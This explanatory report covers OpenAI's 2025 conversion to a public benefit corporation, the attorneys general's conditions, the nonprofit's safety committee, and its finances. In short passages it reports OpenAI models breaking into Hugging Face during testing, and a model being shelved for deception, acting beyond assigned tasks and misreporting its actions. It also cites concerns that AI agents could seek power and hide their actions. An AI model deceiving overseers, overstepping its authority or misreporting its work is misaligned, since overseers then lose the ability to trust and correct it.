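# Tyler Whitmer and OpenAI on what the attorneys general secured in the 2025 restructuring

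## How two attorneys general came to set terms for OpenAI

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, and a charity still heads it. In October 2025 OpenAI converted the business beneath that charity into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, could have contested the conversion in court, but they agreed not to oppose it, on about 20 conditions. OpenAI says on its web page *Our structure* that the charity "continues to control" the business. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who had campaigned against OpenAI's first proposal, thinks the outcome is far better than that proposal but worse than what the charity's purpose required.

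The nonprofit is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware charity that took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. It partly owns the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoints the company's directors. OpenAI calls the October transaction a recapitalization because it replaced an unusual set of ownership interests with ordinary shares.

### A charity that managed a business

A Delaware corporation states its purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The 2020 certificate of OpenAI's nonprofit states its mission, which is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The certificate also dedicates the nonprofit's property irrevocably to its purposes and bars any private person from benefiting from its income or assets. The host Rob Wiblin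 reads out the certificate in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with Whitmer.

OpenAI's mission does not require it to build AGI itself. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Keeping that promise might one day require OpenAI to stop competing to build AGI, the work it was raising investors' money to do. The structure it adopted in 2019 was an attempt to allow for that possibility.

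OpenAI made the change because it needed more money. It had raised about $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024), and in 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take something like $10 billion. So it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit and sold investors a limited claim on it. Under the arrangement described in OpenAI (2019), each investor's return had a limit agreed in advance, called a profit cap, and everything above it went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Investors and employees also signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors'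 interests and the mission might conflict.

The nonprofit had unusually direct control over the for-profit arm. It wholly owned a manager entity, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the for-profit, by 2025 a limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC can write most of its rules in a contract called an operating agreement, and OpenAI's put the duty to the mission and the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not for Private Gain (2025), a letter Whitmer co-signed that May, quotes the clause from an excerpt OpenAI had posted. OpenAI never published the whole agreement, so outsiders had to judge what the nonprofit was giving up without seeing the full terms of its control.

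Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, likewise excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

It is unclear how much of this control the nonprofit actually exercised. A listener wrote to Wiblin that OpenAI had behaved like a traditional tech company for years, and that nonprofit control was a fiction everyone had stopped believing in. Whitmer called this "not a crazy reaction" and said he wished it were untrue. A power that nobody uses matters less than it appears to on paper, but a public official could still have enforced this one.

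### Why a charity answers to an attorney general

Shareholders can sue if they think directors are neglecting their interests. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are often too many, or too vaguely defined, to look after their own interests. Delaware law therefore makes the attorney general their representative. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes this role and identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". A charity's directors owe its beneficiaries a special duty to pursue its stated purpose, and the attorney general can take them to court if they fail to do so.

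California's attorney general also has authority over OpenAI. The office supervises charitable assets under a state statute that covers charities incorporated elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI does both.

Neither official has comparable authority over an ordinary business. They could reach OpenAI's for-profit arm because the nonprofit managed it. If the arm was about to betray the mission, the nonprofit's directors could stop it, and an attorney general could hold them to their duty to do so. If the nonprofit lost control, the attorneys general could still ask whether it was looking after its shares and spending its grants properly, but they could no longer ask, through the nonprofit, how OpenAI was building AGI.

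PBC status would not have filled the gap. Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance profit against the public benefit, but the public cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders with a substantial holding can, most of whom have invested for profit. Whitmer and his co-signatories noted in May 2025 that no reported case showed such a suit succeeding, more than a decade after Delaware passed the statute.

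### From the first plan to the agreements

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert. Her office hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis. It also worked alongside Bonta's office.

OpenAI published its proposal on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI argued that it again needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that at this scale investors wanted conventional equity. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

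The plan did make the mission the PBC's stated public benefit. Whitmer's coalition was wrong when it later wrote, in Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), that OpenAI had made no such commitment. But the plan contained no rule for putting the mission first when it conflicted with profit, and it left the nonprofit with no authority over the business beyond that of a minority shareholder.

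The coalition had first appeared on 17 April 2025 with Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Bonta and Jennings. Its signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and several professors of corporate law. They asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that no price could compensate for losing control, because money would not buy back the same influence over AGI. They compared the plan to a charity for developing nuclear technology safely selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

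The two sides disagreed about what followed from OpenAI's need for capital. The signatories granted that OpenAI's structure put it at a competitive disadvantage, but replied that this was by design. They argued that the board could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission, and was only barred from favoring investors over the mission. They also said OpenAI had not explained why investors' objections to the profit caps would require the nonprofit to lose control as well.

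On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. In OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Board chair Bret Taylor attributed the decision on control to conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office described its role as "engagement and prompting".

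### Whitmer's question about control

Whitmer was wary of the announcement. He had been a partner at Quinn Emanuel, a large trial law firm, and in 2024 he founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that made submissions about OpenAI to the two attorneys general over the following year. On 13 May, eight days after the announcement, he recorded an interview with Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours published as *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)*. Most of the interview is about what it would mean for the nonprofit to "retain control".

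He said that if OpenAI were about to release a model that appeared unsafe, the nonprofit could stop the release as manager of the LLC. If it were instead the controlling shareholder of a PBC, it might have only the power to elect the board, and would have to hope that the board would stop the release.

Once on the PBC's board, those people would owe the duties of PBC directors, whatever the nonprofit wanted, and the law would require them to weigh the mission against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favored profit, but their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The attorneys general would also be weaker, since their power over the business went no further than the nonprofit's.

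All this concerned the default under Delaware law. OpenAI had published almost nothing about how its version of control would work, and Whitmer acknowledged that it could turn out well. The letter he was about to publish asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation giving directors a primary duty to the mission and the Charter. It also asked that the nonprofit keep at least its powers under the operating agreement or, failing that, that the certificate create an equally strong and independent means of enforcement. He saw one advantage in a PBC, which is that its certificate is a public document.

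OpenAI made a partial concession in September. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, published on the 11th, Taylor (2025) put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion and promised that the PBC's charter would establish that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". That wording leaves room for other considerations, whereas under the version the attorneys general obtained in October, directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. On other issues, directors must still balance the mission against other interests, as Whitmer had feared.

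Whitmer credits public advocacy in part, saying it helped give the attorneys general the "courage of their convictions" against a well-funded opponent. He may be right, but the record is not enough to tell, because Jennings had begun her review six months before the April letter and the negotiations took place in private. Still, several of the safeguards in the coalition's letters reappear, in whole or in part, among the October conditions.

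### What the attorneys general and OpenAI signed

OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. The California memorandum is dated 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued the Delaware statement and OpenAI announced that the transaction had closed. Taylor acknowledged in the announcement that OpenAI had made several changes because of its discussions with the two offices.

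The agreements closed two official reviews without a court judgment or a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. People often call the result a settlement, as in the title of the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), but the word suggests a lawsuit and perhaps a judge.

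California's terms are in a contract, a memorandum signed by a senior lawyer in Bonta's department and OpenAI's deputy general counsel (California Attorney General, 2025). It sets out what OpenAI will do, requires disputes to go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and ends only if both sides consent in writing. In return, Bonta promised only not to object to the recapitalization, provided that OpenAI had withheld no material facts, that nothing material changed, and that the nonprofit's board approved the deal. He did not certify that the new structure satisfied charity law, and he expressly reserved all his rights.

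Delaware's document is instead a Statement of No Objection, in which Jennings declares that she will not oppose the transaction, conditional on a list of commitments by OpenAI. The list is largely the same as California's, with some local differences. For instance, only the California memorandum includes a promise to keep both headquarters in that state. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, a journalist's account from the day of the announcement, noted that both offices expressly relied on the conditions being met and kept the option of going to court. It is less clear what a court could do about a breach.

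A week later, on 4 November, Whitmer returned to the podcast. OpenAI had given the conditions little prominence in its announcement, and the press had largely overlooked them. Whitmer had just helped write the coalition's comparison of the old structure, the December 2024 plan and the outcome. He and LASST have continued to follow the issue, and published a further assessment with their allies in September 2026.

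OpenAI does not appear to have answered Whitmer. The closest thing to a reply is its letter to Bonta of 15 May 2025, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), in which OpenAI accuses its critics of "serious misconceptions". Those critics were a different group, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. This report therefore compares two public accounts of the same documents, written for different audiences by parties who have not debated each other.

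## Who controls the company and its safety decisions

OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta in its May letter that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". The nonprofit now has narrower control than when it managed the business directly. It chooses the company's directors, can veto a short list of corporate changes, and can intervene directly on safety and security. OpenAI's claim is fairly accurate for the board and, on paper, for safety, but not for most of what the company does day to day.

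### Appointing and removing directors

The nonprofit controls the company through Class N shares, a special class of stock that only it holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it keeps these shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The Class N shares are separate from the ordinary shares that make up the nonprofit's 26% stake, so it could sell that entire stake and still appoint the company's directors. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026) made this point in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, after OpenAI filed its first paperwork to go public.

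OpenAI also points out that the nonprofit can replace directors at any time. But other shareholders can remove directors too. The memorandum's wording allows for this, since it grants the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not for Private Gain traces the shareholders' power to Article V of the company's certificate of incorporation. Shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

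How well this protects the nonprofit's appointees depends on the size of its stake. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Whitmer described the threshold as two-thirds of the common shares. If the nonprofit owns a fraction *s* of those shares and votes to keep a director, removal requires the support of (2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*) of the remaining shares. With a 26% stake, that is about 90%, so removal fails if holders of a little over 7% of the company's shares side with the nonprofit or do not vote.

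The nonprofit's stake may already be smaller, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the stake fell to 22.3%, according to an update from Not for Private Gain (2026), and investors would need about 86% of the other shares to reach the threshold. If the stake were 10%, they would need about 74%. This assumes one vote per share and a threshold based on all shares. If only votes cast counted, abstentions would help the investors, and about 70% of the other shares could be enough with the nonprofit at 26%.

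Whitmer did not consider investors' power to remove directors a major point. Investors would have to organize a vote of all shareholders, including employees who own stock, while the nonprofit needs only a vote of its own board. With nine directors on the company's board, investors could remove three in a year, but the nonprofit would choose all three replacements. His coalition still counts the rule as a weakness, because shareholders could use it against directors they consider too attached to the mission.

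Dismissing the chief executive has also become harder. The nonprofit's board could once do it by a simple majority, and it fired Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarizes his analysis. Eight of the nine company directors in September 2026 were not employees, so dismissing Altman would have taken six votes, and three directors could have blocked it. The nonprofit could replace directors who resisted, but that would be slower and more conspicuous.

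Six kinds of corporate change need the nonprofit's written approval. Without it, the company cannot:

- change its governance guidelines
- change its stated mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote in director elections, with an exception for one class of common stock
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

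The nonprofit's vetoes make it hard for the company to weaken the nonprofit's powers unless the nonprofit agrees. They give the nonprofit no say over products, prices or most contracts.

### Where only the mission counts

On safety and security, unlike on other matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Whitmer called this rule probably the most important thing the attorneys general obtained. It is in the company's certificate of incorporation. The section of Delaware's corporation law cited in the memorandum allows a certificate to change who manages a corporation and how.

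Suppose delaying a model by two months would cost the company several billion dollars and remove a small risk of serious harm. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the risk, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the money as a loss to shareholders. They might still argue that losing the revenue would set back the mission by leaving OpenAI behind less careful rivals, and the rule does not obviously forbid that argument. How much the rule constrains them therefore depends partly on how honestly they separate the mission from the company's success.

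The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which the certificate does not define, as Aguilar and Bracy noted. The rule clearly covers a decision about whether to release a model that can help with cyberattacks, but it may not cover lobbying. Whitmer's coalition, Not for Private Gain, regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, because profit and the mission can easily conflict there. A company that helps defeat a safety law may save money and leave the public worse protected, and its directors could treat the decision as ordinary business, in which shareholders' interests count.

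Military work is another uncertain case. OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not for Private Gain has asked it to disclose whether the nonprofit's safety committee reviewed the contract.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The nonprofit can intervene directly through that committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety in "model development and deployment". Under the California memorandum, the SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must also give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must send that contract to the attorney general but has not published it.

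The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings. He receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they are given about safety. The committee's other members can sit on both the company's board and the nonprofit's.

Whitmer sees "at least an argument" that the SSC decides for itself what falls within its remit. The mission-only rule covers "all actions and decisions" that the SSC's members take in that role. On this reading, anything the committee treats as a safety issue becomes one. Wiblin concluded that the committee could then place almost any condition on releases.

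This reading calls for caution because the memorandum quotes only a fragment of the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the nonprofit's board delegated the SSC its powers. (Whitmer once gives the year as 2023 in the interview, but the memorandum and his coalition's statement both give 2024.) The rest of the consent could confirm a broad remit or confine the SSC to a particular review process, and the approval right must be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization. In November 2025 Whitmer asked OpenAI to publish the consent, and his coalition was still asking in September 2026.

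It is also unclear how far the SSC can stop work on a model before release. Wiblin guessed that it could probably block training too. The word "development" supports his guess, but the explicit power to halt covers only the "release of models or AI systems". A model can do damage before release, as when OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

At the time of the interview, the SSC had four members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Adam D'Angelo co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general with a background in cybersecurity, and Nicole Seligman is a former Sony executive. Altman had been on the committee when it was formed, and Whitmer was glad he had left. He thought the remaining members were quite a good team.

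Whitmer doubted whether the safety committee's four members would use their power. All four were part-time directors, and blocking a release could cost the company billions of dollars and anger investors such as Microsoft. He said relying on "four volunteer corporate directors" would be a "big failure mode". He wanted the committee to have dedicated staff, and Wiblin thought dozens would not be excessive.

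Under the Support and Services Agreement, the company must give the nonprofit the employees, models, research and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, and the company cannot end the contract without the nonprofit's written consent. Whitmer thinks the SSC could use this agreement to call on company employees and demand access to models and computing power, but the SSC would have to ask for that help. Borrowed employees would also still depend on the company for their pay and careers, so they would not fully replace staff who answer to the committee.

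### The same people on both boards

At the start of September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. So when the nonprofit appoints or overrules the company's directors, most of its directors are appointing or overruling themselves. Directors who sit on both boards owe different duties in each role, and must take annual training on the difference, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

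Whitmer would have preferred that the nonprofit and the company share about two directors, with different people in the other seats. His coalition warned that if the shared directors put the company first, the nonprofit's power to appoint them would be "effectively meaningless" and would mainly protect them from large shareholders. The coalition cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit as a defense against a takeover bid by Musk.

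Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, regards the nonprofit's control as illusory. On the day the recapitalization closed, the group's co-president Robert Weissman called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit business. The overlap between the boards partly supports this criticism, since formal powers offer little protection if the people who hold them never want to use them. But the powers still have some value, because different directors could use them and an attorney general can hold the current directors to their duty to do so.

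The directors' business interests add to the problem. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has documented many of these ties in *The OpenAI Files*. Not for Private Gain counts commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors:

| Director | Business interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
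| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Leads the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |

The agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". But the company's board decides who meets that test. Eight of its nine directors qualify if only employment counts, but only three do if all the ties in the table count, which would put the company in breach. OpenAI's critics have not shown that any of these interests changed a vote. Whitmer acknowledged that some directors may have stepped aside from decisions about the restructuring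 without the public knowing.

Whitmer himself gave the main defense of shared boards. He said overlap is common among related corporations and can reduce friction, because the people who decide what the nonprofit wants can then carry it out at the company. A director with enough courage could tell the company's managers that he was acting for the nonprofit and that they had to comply. This works if the directors already put safety first, but a safeguard should create some friction between the boards when they don't.

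The listener who called the old control a fiction also argued that directors might take a narrower power more seriously when they have recently agreed to it and two attorneys general are watching. Whitmer found that reasonable, though he would still rather have held OpenAI to its original purpose. The nonprofit's board did use its old power in 2023, when it fired Altman. But his return within days showed how hard it can be for a board to make such a decision last, and Whitmer has much the same worry about the SSC.

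### How the nonprofit has used its powers

The best evidence that the SSC intervenes comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback, according to Not for Private Gain, which found this encouraging. The coalition could not tell when or why the SSC had acted. Some of these cases may predate the recapitalization, because the SSC already had its powers in 2024. No public record shows the committee halting a release outright.

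On 28 September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it stayed within its authority and reported its actions accurately.

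The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned product for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that the nonprofit controls such decisions, because Jain works for the company and no public record shows the SSC ordering or requesting this one. The committee has the final say on releases, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA noted that month, so it may well have been involved. Or the company may have acted first because it expected the SSC to object.

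In September 2026 there was still no public evidence that the SSC had its own staff. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only that March, mainly to give grants and run general operations. It had not appointed a chief executive, and its board was in charge. Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not for Private Gain objected that this ignores what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so the remark may mean less than the coalition fears, but it is an odd description of an organization whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

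The SSC has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on company employees to tell it what is going wrong. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other oversight bodies. They argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. If they are right about their colleagues, the SSC may find it harder to learn about problems in time to act.

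The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. Whitmer had said it would be a good sign if OpenAI chose someone with real expertise in AI safety, and a bad sign if it chose an ally of Altman. In July, OpenAI added Vélez and Vince to both boards, so neither counts toward the requirement.

On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgments. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model could threaten its developers.

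In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he took the job because of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put that risk at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thinks AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself, so that each improvement produces better automated researchers and progress accelerates sharply. Developers also train AI agents to collect as much reward as possible, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing.

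Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make this risk acceptable, but he believes OpenAI could reduce it substantially if it "rises to the occasion". He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify. He has the expertise that Whitmer asked for. His statement mentions only a seat on the nonprofit's board. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment also meets the requirement for a second separate director, seven weeks before the deadline.

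## What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The attorneys general obtained much of what Whitmer's coalition wanted on safety, but less on AGI control, money and the Charter. The nonprofit lost its exclusive claim to govern AGI and exchanged its right to OpenAI's largest profits for ordinary shares. OpenAI kept the Charter but left it out of the company's certificate of incorporation.

### Control of AGI

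The old structure reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's license, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI if it thought that was best for humanity.

OpenAI may now sell AGI like any other product. Under the terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any AGI that OpenAI develops by then. Whitmer understood that Microsoft could also commercialize that AGI on its own.

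The nonprofit can still block an AGI system on safety grounds through the SSC. But a system could pass every safety test and still concentrate wealth in a few hands. The nonprofit could once have decided how to handle that problem. Now the company's directors decide, unless the SSC treats it as a safety issue, and they must weigh the mission against shareholders' returns.

Not for Private Gain called this a "poignant loss". The coalition thought commercial success had started as a way to fund AGI that a charity would govern, but had become a goal in itself. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company it does not control. He took some consolation in the PBC form, which at least allows directors to pursue the mission. He also assumed Microsoft's license was not exclusive, which would leave OpenAI free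 to use AGI for the public good.

How much the loss matters depends on how quickly AI transforms society. If AGI soon leads to systems far more capable than people, whoever controls it could gain enormous power, and a charity able to step in would be very valuable. Wiblin contrasted this with a gradualist view, in which AI spreads through the economy as a product and people benefit by using it. There might then be no single moment when the nonprofit needed to take over. Wiblin was unsure "how much to cry about this one". Whitmer thought rapid change was likely enough that the loss "stings".

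Wiblin also doubted that the nonprofit was the right body to distribute the wealth from AGI. He expects governments to do that through taxes, and he would not want people to depend on OpenAI's charity to pay their bills. This is a good answer to the worry about money, but the nonprofit could previously also decide whether to sell AGI at all.

The coalition acknowledged that the nonprofit's control of AGI would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document for a US share offering, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It had not decided when to go ahead with the offering.

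### Shares in place of capped profits

The nonprofit's old financial interest was a small equity stake, which a 2023 news report put at about 2%, and a right to all profits above investors' caps. That right would have paid nothing unless OpenAI became extremely profitable, but according to Obsolete, it might eventually have delivered trillions of dollars. Obsolete's account of the final deal called the end of the caps an "enormous loss".

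In January 2025, the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive a stake worth about $30 billion. That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money. In the final deal, the nonprofit received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises enough.

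Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much investors could have earned before reaching their caps. Suppose everyone except the nonprofit could have received at most *C* dollars in total, and the business eventually paid out a larger sum, *V*. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*. A 26% stake gives it 0.26*V*, so the old terms were better for the nonprofit if *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*.

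If *C* were $1 trillion and the business paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from its shares. If *C* were $10 trillion, the same payout would not have brought anyone to a cap, and the nonprofit would have received only its 2%, or $100 billion. These figures leave out the warrant and any later dilution. OpenAI has not published the caps that applied by 2025, so outsiders cannot tell which example is closer to the truth.

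One clear advantage of shares is that the nonprofit can sell them now, whereas profits above the caps might have arrived decades later or never. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's announcement of the closing, Taylor (2025) emphasized that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

### What the warrant might be worth

The warrant pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or more than about 16.6% a year, compounded. The 26% stake implied a valuation of $500 billion at closing, so a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares.

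Some of that growth has already happened. OpenAI's March 2026 valuation was $730 billion, excluding the new money. If the company had issued no other shares since October, its share price had risen by about 46% and would need to rise by about 14% a year from then on.

Whitmer and his coalition described the target as one the company could reach at any time within 15 years. OpenAI's structure page instead ties the payment to the share price when the warrant expires, around October 2040. Under those terms, the nonprofit would receive nothing if the price passed the target in 2032 but was below it at expiry. OpenAI also says the nonprofit will receive more equity the further the price exceeds the target. If the warrant works like many others, the nonprofit would get almost no shares at just over ten times the starting price, and half the maximum at twenty times.

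OpenAI has not disclosed the maximum. Wiblin suspected that it was small, since OpenAI would otherwise have been keen to announce it. Whitmer could imagine the warrant roughly matching the value of the old caps, or being a "total fig leaf". He doubted that it could be "embarrassingly small", because the nonprofit had its own financial advisers and, by his account, Jennings agreed not to object only if her own advisers found the terms fair to the nonprofit. But a fair price is usually one within a reasonable range, so the nonprofit may still have received less than it could have.

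The first real evidence of the warrant's value came in December 2026, from the nonprofit's first tax filing since the recapitalization. *The New York Times* obtained the filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report. At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in shares. If the second figure is an estimate of the warrant's value, the warrant was worth almost a fifth as much as the equity, and Wiblin's suspicion looks too pessimistic. But such an estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the next 15 years, and readers cannot tell from the reported figure how many shares the nonprofit could receive.

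Other financial documents have added little. OpenAI's S-1 was confidential. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports figures from the company's audited accounts, including a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the value of convertible interests and a "warrant liability", but gives no terms for the nonprofit's warrant.

The nonprofit's shares have probably gained value since the filing date, although its percentage stake has fallen. At the coalition's estimate of 22.3%, they were worth about $190 billion in March 2026.

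The coalition also worried that the warrant would encourage the nonprofit to favor speed over caution, and that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases. This worry is weaker if only the share price in 2040 counts, because the nonprofit then gains nothing from reaching the target early. A more serious problem is that the warrant could encourage risk-taking. Suppose the company can choose between a strategy certain to multiply the share price by nine and a gamble with an even chance of multiplying it by 18 or reducing it to zero. The expected value of the nonprofit's shares is the same, but the warrant can pay out only if the company gambles.

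The mission-only rule may not remove this incentive, because the nonprofit can spend its own gains on the mission.

### The $25 billion pledge

In the October 2025 announcement, OpenAI said the nonprofit would initially commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to "technical solutions to AI resilience". The second area covers practical protections against the risks of AI, much as cybersecurity protects banks and power grids. OpenAI set no date for spending the money.

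The second area is closer to the mission than the health care, education and science in the December 2024 plan. Wiblin thought medical research was a worthy cause but an odd fit for a charity devoted to AGI. By October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's website listed a third program, for civil society and philanthropy. The foundation's recent projects included AI forecasting for small farmers.

The nonprofit has spent only a small part of its $25 billion pledge so far. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025. It then approved $1 billion in grants in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to commit the full amount. US law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion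 for a foundation this size. The nonprofit is not a private foundation, so this rule does not apply to it.

The nonprofit will probably have to sell or borrow against its shares to give away large sums. Selling $25 billion of them at the March 2026 price would reduce a 22.3% stake to about 19.4% and leave the nonprofit with fewer votes to protect the directors it appoints.

Whitmer would have preferred the nonprofit to receive a share of the company's revenue. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that charitable funding would be "commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits", but the final deal links that funding to the share price. One percent of the company's 2025 revenue would have been about $131 million, three times what the nonprofit gave away that year. Wiblin replied that the nonprofit would have had to accept a smaller stake in exchange, and that it could cover its running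 costs by selling a few shares each year.

Whitmer's larger concern was the nonprofit's independence. The most useful safety research might expose flaws in OpenAI's own models and cost the company money. His coalition feared that the nonprofit would avoid funding such research and prefer projects that help the company, such as teaching laid-off workers to use ChatGPT.

### The Charter's legal force

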